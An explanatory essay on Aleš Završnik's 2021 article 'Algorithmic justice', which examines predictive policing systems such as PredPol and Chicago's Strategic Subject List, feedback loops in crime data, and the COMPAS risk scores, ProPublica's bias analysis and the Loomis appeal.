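# Aleš Završnik's article "Algorithmic justice" (European Journal of Criminology, 2021)

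## The article and its argument

"Algorithmic justice: algorithms and big data in criminal justice settings" is an article by the Slovenian criminologist Aleš Završnik on how data analysis changes the work of police and criminal courts. The *European Journal of Criminology* published it online in September 2019 and in print in 2021 (volume 18, issue 5). Završnik is a full professor of criminology at the University of Ljubljana and director of the Institute of Criminology at its Faculty of Law, according to his speaker's profile on the Slovenian government's website (GOV.SI, *Democracy or algocracy*). The article appeared during a research project on "automated justice" that the Slovenian Research Agency funded from 2018 to 2021, as Završnik (2019) notes in another paper. This account of the article's contents is based on its published abstract and other writers' descriptions.

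An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a computer follows to turn data into a result. In machine learning, programmers leave part of that list open and a program fills it in from past examples. For example, it can work out from thousands of old bail cases which features were associated with a missed court date. "Big data" refers to collections of records so large, varied and fast-growing that people can use them only with such methods. Završnik's phrase "algorithmic justice" refers to criminal justice in which such analysis shapes how officials learn about crime and make decisions about it.

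Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and directs police accordingly. Risk assessment tools are questionnaires or models that score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date; COMPAS is a commercial one that some US courts use. Both practices bear on discretion, an official's legal freedom to choose among permitted decisions in a particular case. They also bear on due process, the procedural protections owed to an accused person (European lawyers speak of the right to a fair trial).

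### The argument of the abstract

*Algorithmic justice* (Završnik, 2021) begins with the claim that mathematics is offering "a new language for understanding and responding to crime". Governments have kept crime statistics since the nineteenth century, but Završnik argues that the new tools change how people produce knowledge about crime. A detective investigating a robbery looks for a cause and a culprit. An analyst can instead look for features that robberies tend to share and, without knowing a cause or culprit, draw usable conclusions about people and places where nothing has happened yet.

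Criminal procedure developed around the requirement that the state have grounds to suspect a particular person of a particular act, and then prove it. Završnik then argues that officials violate established rules of procedure when they act on the results of algorithmic analysis. He adds that the tools blur regulatory boundaries, undercut existing safeguards and abolish "subjectivity and case-specific narratives". The article closes by discussing the social and political context of algorithmic justice.

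The article may be more cautious than the strong verbs "violate" and "abolish" in its abstract suggest. *Digitized Criminal Justice* (Rochow, 2022), a master's thesis from the University of California, Irvine, that reviews this literature, reports that Završnik thinks digital tools should only support judges, because they *might* increase violations of defendants' rights. Relying on a score undermines equality if the judge doesn't know that the tool tends to rate some social groups as more dangerous than others. It also undermines the right to a defence if the defendant cannot question how the court arrived at the score behind a punishment. The problem in both cases is opacity, meaning that trade secrecy or technical complexity prevents those affected from seeing how a score was produced.

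The point about defence is stronger because it holds even for an accurate, unbiased tool. But neither point shows that a court breaks the rules merely by looking at a score. A court could largely address both by disclosing the formula and its error rates.

### Earlier versions, 2017 and 2018

Završnik had made much of the argument two years before the article went online. In *Algorithmic Surveillance* (2017), he claimed that big data was turning democracy and the rule of law into "algocracy", the rule of the algorithm. The full paper, in Slovenian, covers insurance, hiring, stock trading and elections as well as criminal justice.

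The article's treatment of knowledge is its most developed part. Scientists used to propose a theory and check it against data, but enthusiasts for big data hold that theory can now emerge from the data. Završnik (2017) follows the geographer Rob Kitchin in identifying four assumptions behind this view: that the data cover the whole field, that nobody needs a theory beforehand, that data speak for themselves without human bias, and that anyone who can read the resulting chart can interpret it, however little they know of the subject. He doubts all four and explains why they appeal to those who punish. If the data speak for themselves, responding to crime becomes a matter of computing power, and nobody has to ask what causes crime or whose interests the analysis serves. Citing the historian of statistics Alain Desrosières, he concedes that modern states have always used numbers to justify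 their power. But he argues that private firms now hold the knowledge and sell it to the highest bidder.

Završnik's claim about algocracy, or rule by algorithm, is less well supported. He takes the term from the writer Evgeny Morozov. One of his main examples is the 2016 US presidential election, whose result he attributes to the power of data. But one explanation he lists is that the Democrats trusted their own algorithm, Ada, too much, and it underrated rural voters in poorer industrial states. That is better evidence for automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's recommendation even when they may overrule it. The philosopher John Danaher's argument about algocracy is narrower and doesn't depend on the election. Leaving privacy aside, *The Threat of Algocracy* asks whether reliance on algorithms damages the moral or political legitimacy of public decisions.

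Završnik includes some of the best evidence for using algorithms in court. He describes research by Jon Kleinberg, Jure Leskovec and colleagues on bail, the release of defendants before trial. Judges in Kentucky released 73% of defendants on average, and 17% of those went on to reoffend or evade trial. The researchers built a model from some 360,000 Kentucky decisions, using 40 features of each case, such as age at first arrest. At every release rate they tried, the model's choices led to fewer defendants reoffending or evading trial than the judges' choices did. Završnik accepts the result but objects that such a model is limited to past decisions and misses unusual cases. Defenders reply that a learning system will take an unusual case into account the next time. He answers that new circumstances will always arise, and that it takes human judgement to recognise that they are new and that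 they change the outcome of a case. This is a good argument against replacing judges with algorithms, though it is weaker against using algorithms to advise them.

He also describes the probation service in Philadelphia, where 295 staff supervised nearly 50,000 people. A model scored each person as low, medium or high risk before release from prison. An officer might have 400 low-risk cases, but only 50 if they were high-risk. The score therefore decides how closely the state watches someone, and its mistakes affect individuals. Završnik points out that even if 80% of the people in a postcode took part in crime, it would not follow that any given resident did. One such mistake is to label someone high risk who does not go on to reoffend. Statisticians measure it with the false positive rate, which is the share of all non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled high risk.

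Završnik (2018) condensed the argument in *A.I. and Criminal Justice*, a slide talk at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg on 27 June that year, and added that new security terms are displacing legal ones. "Person of interest" replaces suspect, accused or convicted person, and "escalating behavior" replaces criminal behaviour. A "signature strike" hits someone who fits a pattern rather than, as before, an identified person.

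The slides contain keywords and little reasoning, but the point is easy to reconstruct. Unlike being found interesting, being a suspect is a legal status, which requires the police to have grounds and gives the person rights, such as the right to a lawyer. In the 2017 paper, Završnik had already cited Amber Marks, Ben Bowling and Colman Keenan for the view that mathematical analysis erodes the distinctions between the innocent, the suspected, the accused and the convicted. The blurred boundaries mentioned in the 2021 abstract probably include these.

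The rest of the talk went through eight risks:

1. Methods move from one field into another with different values. Companies first used these algorithms to sell things, the 2017 paper recalls, and a bad guess cost them some profit. Criminal justice sometimes has to put fairness above efficiency.
2. People build the algorithms and clean the data, and their errors and earlier choices go in too.
3. Discrimination can arise in the data analysis itself. A programmer may exclude race and the program may still reconstruct it from other features, such as where someone lives.
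4. Machine bias joins human bias. Završnik asks whether anyone can remove it, and then whether anyone should want to.
5. Police may watch some districts and some types of crime too much, and others too little.
6. The law may stop developing, because a model built on old decisions repeats them. Završnik calls this "the eternal past". It includes the feedback loop, in which forecasts steer police, whose new records then seem to confirm the forecasts.
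7. Subjectivity and the narrative of the particular case disappear.
8. Human rights suffer, among them the presumption of innocence, the right to cross-examine witnesses (he cites the Loomis case, from Wisconsin) and the right to a reasoned decision.

Biased records and uneven policing also affect justice without computers, so those items need to be compared with human practice before they count against algorithms. The seventh item is different because, if it is true, algorithms remove something that even prejudiced judges provided.

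### Subjectivity and the story of the case

Završnik uses "subjectivity" in two senses. In the 2017 paper, the subjectivity that disappears is the decision-maker's. He argues that a system becomes fully efficient only when it has removed the human subject, who is a source of uncertainty and perhaps of resistance. In the slides, the case narrative disappears too, and with it the defendant as someone with a history and reasons. There he credits the step "from narrative to database" to the criminologist Katja Franko Aas and adds a further step of his own, from database to automated justice.

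The phrase "from narrative to database" comes from the title of an article, Aas (2004), which Aas followed with a book, *Sentencing in the Age of Information* (2005), containing a chapter called "The End of 'Delinquent With a Soul'". Judges traditionally came to know an offender through a story, whereas a database holds separate entries that a clerk can sort and compare without one. Rochow summarises the thesis as saying that once courts think in entries, why a person offended stops mattering and the system turns to managing risk. Aas was writing before machine learning reached the courts, and her examples were risk assessment instruments, sentencing guidelines and computerised sentencing information. She thought all of these offered judges pre-programmed answers.

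Katrina Geddes's *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022) applies the idea to predictive algorithms. Geddes, of New York University's law school, thinks the usual complaints about bias and secrecy miss something, because they imply that a fair and open algorithm would be fine. Criminal law treats the defendant as someone who forms intentions, acts on them and has an open future. Statistics about other people do not fit that view of the defendant. Suppose 99% of the people at a concert sneaked in and you bought a ticket. If a court convicts you because of that percentage, your decision to pay made no difference to the verdict.

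Geddes sees the same defect in risk scores. They infer a defendant's future from data about what other people did, so the defendant cannot change the score by behaving differently. Automation bias then makes the score hard to challenge, so a personal story told "in halting tones" does badly against a number that looks objective. In a study Geddes cites, risk information turned poverty from a reason for leniency into a reason for prison. Judges who had the information were more likely to incarcerate relatively poor defendants than relatively affluent ones (61.2% against 44.4%).

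Završnik does not propose a ban, leaves open whether the tools do more good than harm, and warns against nostalgia for the self-determining individual of liberal theory, whom the article regards as always partly a fiction. The article's own evidence also fits poorly with its title, because plea bargaining had silenced most US defendants before any algorithm arrived. About 95% never go to trial, and few of the rest testify.

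The best evidence on how numbers affect what happens in court comes from Mona Lynch's *The Narrative of the Number* (2019), a study of drug cases in US federal courts. Between December 2012 and July 2014, Lynch repeatedly visited four court districts, observed more than 300 proceedings, interviewed 75 people (among them judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers) and collected case files. She examined the federal sentencing guidelines, one of the things Aas had in mind. They give each defendant an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from 1 to 6, and a table with 258 cells converts the pair into a sentencing range in months. The history category is based on points: three for each earlier prison sentence of more than thirteen months, two for other sentences of at least sixty days, and one for most lesser sentences. Since 2005 the guidelines have been advisory, but judges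 must still calculate them. Lynch concentrated on criminal history because lawyers hardly ever dispute the arithmetic, so this is where numbers should be most likely to replace stories.

Lynch found that lawyers and judges used the score as material for a biography. She describes three ways they did this, illustrating each with cases that use invented names.

Sometimes one side attacks the sentencing formula, as the prosecutor did in the case of Neal Deland, who had sold 5.5 grams of crack cocaine. A court threw out two of his earlier convictions because of misconduct at a state drug laboratory. Together with a small general cut for drug offences, this lowered his sentencing range from 151–188 months to 18–24. The prosecutor complained that Deland himself had not changed, and presented his life as a story of incorrigibility that began with a schoolyard fight at thirteen. The defence began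 his story earlier, when someone had apparently left him in a garbage can as a newborn. The judge sentenced him to 48 months.

More often, both sides accept the score and argue about what it means. Dominic Chessman's plea agreement set a range of 168 to 210 months. The prosecutor argued from his record that he would never stop offending, while his lawyer described him as fragile and said he would be 62 on release. The judge started with his previous sentence of 151 months, added three years as a fitting increase, and sentenced him to 187 months.

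The third way is to reach a judgement first and find the number afterwards. Franklin Samuels, who was elderly and ill, had helped his son sell one gram of heroin, and the guidelines gave 8 to 14 months. The judge thought nothing had ever deterred Samuels. He moved him from criminal history category II to VI, raised the offence level from 10 to 15 without explaining the calculation, and sentenced him to 48 months.

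Lynch concludes that quantification gets its power in court through narrative. Rochow, whose thesis committee included Lynch, uses Lynch's study against Aas and her successors, and calls the displacement of narrative a speculative idea that still needs empirical testing. That seems right for the sentencing guidelines Aas discusses. The cases also count against an assumption that Završnik and Geddes appear to share, that the individual story protects the defendant. Deland's own lawyer defended the formula, and both Deland and Samuels would have received shorter sentences if the judge had relied on the number alone.

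It is less certain how far this carries over to machine learning. Lynch picked her cases to illustrate each strategy, so they do not show how common each one is. The guidelines are also public, so a lawyer can recompute the points, show which old conviction produced them and build a story on it. A secret or very complex score would give the lawyer much less to work with. Rochow does cite research by Hartmann and Wenzelburger on an algorithmic risk tool in Wisconsin's courts, where practitioners used the score as a reference point that eased their uncertainty but still relied on their own judgement. But Lynch expects numbers to determine decisions more easily where officials are far from the people they govern, and thinks numbers have less influence in the courtroom because opposing lawyers argue over one person at a time. By that reasoning, Završnik's claim is most likely to hold outside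 the courtroom, where officials sort people they have never met.

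## Predictive policing: forecasts of places and lists of people

Završnik's argument should be strongest for predictive policing, because police forecasts sort people whom the officers using them have mostly never met. Some systems produce a map of where to patrol, and others produce a list of people ranked by how likely they are to be involved in violence.

### How a crime record becomes a patrol

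In 2020, Završnik traced predictive policing back to CompStat ("computer statistics"), a police management system in which officers map recent crimes and meet weekly to discuss how to improve the figures. People had to spot the patterns themselves, and they assumed next week would look like last week. Završnik thinks CompStat already drew attention to the surface of crime rather than its causes. Newer software finds the patterns by itself, and he thinks it has gone from supporting decisions to making them.

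PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles and other US cities, borrows its method from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and the program treats crimes the same way. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in area r at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

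Here μ_r is the area's usual rate, and the sum runs over every earlier crime recorded there, where t_i is the time of each crime. θ is the average number of further crimes one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.05 expected crimes a day to its area at first, and about half that a week later. Each day the program recalculates the rates, the police patrol the areas with the highest ones, and whatever the officers record there goes into the next calculation.

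The formula contains nothing about individuals or race. According to the news outlet The Markup (2021), the company has said this "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations associated with other systems.

Precobs, a program for forecasting burglaries, leaves more decisions to its operator. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a three-year study of police forces in Germany and Switzerland, describes a Monday morning in a Swiss station in 2016. An officer loads the weekend's burglaries into the program, which marks areas where it expects follow-up burglaries within 72 hours. He checks each alert against the underlying reports and rejects one because the break-in looks connected to relationship trouble, not to a professional who might return. For the rest he writes short memos with a map and suggested measures. These go to a planning office and then to local stations,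 whose patrols may watch the area, stop cars or check people.

The software doesn't seem to be making the decisions here. The officer dismissed the alert using the kind of case-specific story that Završnik fears algorithms will abolish. He reviewed only the alerts the program had raised, though, so he could reject a bad forecast but not add a missing one. We also can't tell from one dismissed alert how often operators overrule the program.

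Egbert and Leese stress that a forecast has to pass through several parts of a police force before it affects anything on the street. Even officers who follow it may never see a burglar, since their visible presence is meant to deter burglary, so it is hard for them to learn from experience whether the forecast was any good. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, cite interviews with 40 Police Scotland practitioners who disliked predictive risk assessment and worried that reliance on data would erode community policing.

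There is little evidence that patrolling forecast areas prevents crime. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found two peer-reviewed field experiments, with conflicting results. The software's developers co-wrote one of them, which reported that the program predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as an analyst. Patrols that used the program reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, according to the same study, while patrols that used analysts' predictions had no significant effect. The other experiment tested a different system and found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing.

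Jorgensen and colleagues write that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have shown no preventive benefit, but neither of the two studies they cite tested PredPol. One is that second experiment, and the other is an evaluation of Chicago's list of people. The favourable trial is therefore still the most direct evidence about PredPol, though the people who ran it had a stake in the result.

### The feedback loop

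Završnik calls the feedback loop the "vicious circle" of over-policing. It can start from a small difference in recorded offences. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, and police record 30 in a district they patrol and 10 in one they don't. The records start at 12 for district A and 10 for district B, and the department sends every patrol to whichever district has more.

| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
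|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| After one year | 42 | 20 | 68% |
| After two years | 72 | 30 | 71% |

District A's share keeps rising towards 75%, because it supplies 30 of every 40 new records. The two districts have had equal crime throughout.

Much of this comes from the rule that the district with more recorded offences gets every patrol. If the department divided patrols, and with them the 20 extra recorded offences, in proportion to past records, A's share would drop to 53% after a year and keep falling towards half. It would fall because police record ten offences in each district regardless of patrols. Without those ten, A would stay at 55%, since each district's share of new records would match its share of patrols.

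Crimes reported by victims have the same steadying effect. If victims report 60 of the 100 offences in each district and patrols uncover only five more, A's share of the records settles near 52%, close to its true share of 50%. But a department that sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime would still leave B without any. The example also assumes that patrols prevent no crime. If they deterred enough offences in A, its new records could fall below B's, and the patrols would eventually move to B.

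The loop should be stronger for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession and drunk driving, than for offences that somebody reports. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*.

The best-known test, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use. Nobody had measured drug use street by street, so Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

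Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When they simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, the gap between its forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

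Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had picked drugs because a health survey offered an independent check. She added that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that her argument was about any program that learns from uncorrected police records. That is a fair point about how such programs work, but drug possession is close to the worst case, and the Oakland numbers shouldn't be applied to burglary, which victims often report.

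Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random decides which district the officer visits. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another of the same colour is added. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going to the district with the higher rate every time.

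Ensign and colleagues then used Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of police to the first area, but in the urn model that share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, with the same weight as those found by police, reduced the error but did not remove it. Putting the Oakland rates into the paper's equation gives about 60%, which is a modest distortion and no longer a runaway loop. This result depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

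They also propose a fix that doesn't change the program itself. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the forecast, and only 10% of those they discover in the other. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the ordinary version fluctuated widely and missed the correct split, while the fixed version stayed close to it. If filtering the data can correct the forecasts, the vicious circle comes from how police use them and isn't inherent in forecasting. But filtering can't recover crimes that nobody reports or discovers.

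Evidence from real patrols is scarcer. According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), P. Jeffrey Brantingham, George Mohler and Matthew Valasik compared days when officers followed the software with days when they followed human analysts. The proportion of arrests that involved minorities was about the same either way, but officers made more arrests in the software's hotspots. The researchers suggested that the forecasts were more accurate, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests were themselves biased. The study therefore offers some reassurance that the software is no worse than analysts, but little evidence on whether both rely on the same skewed records. A feedback loop in its early stages would also be expected to produce more arrests in the hotspots.

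Završnik regards under-policing as the more serious problem. In the example above, 90 of district B's 100 offences go unrecorded every year, and its victims get little help. He makes the same point about types of crime. Many European legal systems follow a principle of legality, which requires the authorities to prosecute all crimes, not just the ones they choose. Forecasts of street crime draw attention away from offences by executives, doctors and other respectable people. His example is financiers who packaged bad mortgages and impoverished large numbers of people, and whose conduct ends up looking like bad luck rather than crime.

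Završnik is right that these programs do nothing about financial crime, but police neglected it long before they had forecasting software. A program that forecasts burglary is no more biased for ignoring fraud than a burglary squad is. His complaint would be stronger if the money spent on forecasting street crime would otherwise have paid for fraud investigators.

### Chicago's "heat list"

The Chicago Police Department began scoring individuals in 2012. It officially called the result the Strategic Subject List, and newspapers called it the heat list. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the version the department issued in March 2013.

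That version counted the people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. It also counted links at one remove, where someone arrested with the subject had also been arrested with a later victim. The model covered five years, gave recent arrests more weight, and made the risk rise increasingly fast as links accumulated. It scored some people at thousands of times the risk of the general public, which the evaluators thought was probably an artefact of the curve, so the modellers capped the score at "500+". Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers and everyone at the cap. Headquarters then used its own intelligence to change some of the names, which brought the total to 426 people.

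Those changes left many people with high scores off the list, which made an evaluation possible. The researchers started from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrests and other respects. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four when the list appeared, but the researchers found similar drops when they assumed it had started several months earlier.

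The one clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate rests on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. The list was meant to identify likely victims, so this use is an example of the blurred categories Završnik criticizes.

The forecasts were also weak in absolute terms. Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list. About 0.7% of listed people died by homicide, compared with 0.4% of the larger group with links to victims. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 top-ranked people on an improved version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a far more useful result.

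The police made little use of the 2013 list. The researchers sat in on 48 presentations at CompStat meetings, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. District commanders had no instructions on what to do with the names, so most told officers to contact the people listed. The failure to reduce shootings therefore can't show that prediction is useless, since nobody had attached a real prevention programme to the list.

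Robert McDaniel was one of the people listed. In 2013, when he was 22, a police commander came to his home and warned him not to commit any more crimes. According to Knight Science Journalism, he had several arrests but only one minor conviction, and his best friend had been killed. Someone later shot him twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which draws on Matt Stroud's reporting in The Verge, blames the list.

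Završnik discusses McDaniel's case in relation to the presumption of innocence. He quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who says that police judged McDaniel dangerous largely because he was unlucky in where he lived and whom he knew. The legal argument is strained because the presumption mainly protects people accused of a crime, and a visit with a warning is neither a charge nor a punishment.

The department's use of later versions supports Završnik's argument better. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that almost 400,000 people had a score by July 2018. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got one, even for a minor non-violent offence, while a gunshot victim whom police had never arrested did not. The model counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. Someone who received an official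 warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest. An arrest that ended in acquittal could therefore lead to harsher charges later, which comes close to what the presumption of innocence forbids.

The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and officers misunderstood them. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed members according to the department's data.

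McDaniel at least found out that he was on a list. Carlo Gatti, a legal researcher writing in the University of Turku's *Crime before it happens*, points out that only the police receive a forecast, so nobody else gets a decision they could ask a human to review. Forecasts of places are especially hard to challenge, because police can reply that they have not profiled anyone. A driver stopped in a flagged area may never learn that a forecast brought the police there.

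### Which systems survive

Chicago shut down its scoring programme on 1 November 2019. Galis, Gundhus and Vradis write in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* (2025) that predictive policing has lost much of its appeal over the past decade. They also note that the boundary between it and other "intelligence-led" police work was always loose. Even so, individual forces may still run PredPol or Precobs in 2026, and forces can keep forecasting under another name.

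British police remain interested in forecasting hotspots. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to judge 13 uses of AI, with racial bias as the main concern. All three groups that rated hotspot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable in specific settings with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated the profiling of individuals said police should not use it at all, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how well it might be done.

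## Risk scores in court: COMPAS, Loomis and Walls

Risk scores for individuals are common in US courts, though all four of those British groups rejected them for police work. A defendant usually knows about the score and has a lawyer, unlike a driver whom police stop because of a forecast, so judges have had to decide how far defendants may challenge their scores.

### How a tool turns answers into a score

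Some tools are little more than a table of points. Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which Pruss (2023) describes in *Ghosting the Machine*, gives points for age, gender, earlier convictions, the type of current offence and any juvenile record. Its developers gave more weight to features more strongly associated with reconviction. Age adds five points for someone under 21 and none for someone over 49. The total runs from 0 to 18, and cut-offs divide it into low, typical and high risk.

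COMPAS draws on 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Defendants answer some of them, and the rest are answered from criminal records. In Broward County, Florida, each defendant gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, violence and missing a court date. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, keeps the calculation secret.

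Corrections departments first used such tools to plan the supervision of people on probation or parole. Their use then spread to sentencing, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Some states, such as Kentucky, now require judges to consider a risk assessment. Broward County mainly uses COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial.

The tools predict reoffending better than chance, but not by a wide margin. A common test pairs people who reoffended with people who didn't and measures how often the tool gave the reoffender the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite results of 64% to 73% for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS.

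They also point out that most of these tools use old-fashioned statistics. They could find only one machine learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This weakens part of Završnik's case, because in 2020 he described AI systems in criminal justice as inherently opaque. COMPAS seems to be roughly a weighted sum, which a lawyer could follow if the company published the weights. It is opaque mostly because of a commercial decision, which a court or legislature could refuse to accept.

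### ProPublica's study and the maker's reply

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica tested in 2016 whether COMPAS made the same mistakes about Black and white defendants. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial scores, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They then compared error rates for 7,214 people over two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

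| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Ugwudike (2022), in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, mixes up the two kinds of error, giving 48% as the false positive rate for Black defendants when it is the false negative rate for white defendants. The percentages are also approximate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important mistake in the datasets behind the two-year comparison.

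ProPublica concluded from the false positive rates that COMPAS was biased. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant replied that these rates do not account for the different proportions of Black and white defendants who reoffend. The company's standard was predictive parity, which means a flag is right equally often in each group. COMPAS nearly meets that standard in ProPublica's own figures.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people reoffend and the tool flags 50, 30 of them correctly. The 20 wrong flags fall on the 50 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In group B, 20 people reoffend and the tool flags 20, 12 of them correctly. The eight wrong flags fall on the 80 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 10%. In both groups, 60% of the flags are correct and the tool flags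 60% of the reoffenders.

The reason is visible in a formula:

false positive rate = share of reoffenders flagged × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags)

For group A this gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.67, or 40%, and for group B 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.67, or 10%. The two calculations differ only in the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders. To bring group B up to 40%, the tool would have to flag 32 people who don't reoffend. Even if it also flagged all 20 reoffenders, only 38% of the people it flagged in group B would reoffend. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, no imperfect tool can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in highly unusual circumstances.

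So unequal false positive rates don't prove that somebody built a prejudiced tool, but the company's standard doesn't settle whether the tool is fair. A judge reading a score wants to know how often a flag is right. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because a mistaken flag could put them in jail.

The reoffending rates are also a problem because they count arrests. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, as in the feedback loop, some of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A tool could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime one of them commits. This is the weakest point in the company's reply, which uses those rates to explain the unequal errors.

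### Would a model release the right people?

Završnik's 2017 paper described research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on bail decisions in Kentucky. In 2020 he discussed the same team's larger study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which used records of 1.36 million pretrial cases. In the researchers' simulations, following a machine learning model could reduce missed court dates and new crimes by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates or new crimes. Racial disparities also fell. The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and by being too strict with low-risk people facing a serious charge.

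Završnik repeated his point that a case may depend on facts the model leaves out. He also objected that researchers can only see what released defendants did, so nobody knows how the jailed ones would have behaved. He argued too that reducing crime is only one aim of criminal justice, which must also reach decisions fairly.

The objection about jailed defendants identifies a real difficulty, which the researchers had addressed in two ways. Cases reached judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could estimate how people jailed by strict judges would have behaved from the behavior of similar people whom lenient judges had released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

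Facts missing from an algorithm are a problem only if judges use those facts well. When the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges, it did better than the judges did. The model kept their general habits but not their departures from those habits in individual cases, so the departures seem to have made decisions worse on average. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which a minority outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of details it didn't have. The weaker judges held an out-of-state address against defendants, although it predicted little.

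Završnik's point about other aims applies much less to these bail cases, where judges were required by law to consider only flight and rearrest, than to sentencing, where judges also weigh what an offender deserves. A research model's success is also weak evidence of how well the tools that courts use perform. In another study the review cites, the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor bail tool, had a higher false positive rate than judges working alone.

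### What a defendant may see

Eric Loomis was accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, included COMPAS scores showing high risk in all three categories, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

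In his 2020 paper, Završnik mistakenly says that the court refused to release Loomis on parole. This makes the case look milder than it was, because parole concerns when a prisoner gets out, and the judge mentioned the score while deciding whether to send Loomis to prison at all. The presentence report had warned against using the score for that decision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score judged him by what other people had done, and that it took account of his gender. In 2016 all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. He had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times), and he could correct any errors. The court held that the score would have threatened his right to an individual sentence only if it had been decisive. It also thought that ignoring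 gender would make the tool less accurate for both men and women. ProPublica's figures support this: 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men.

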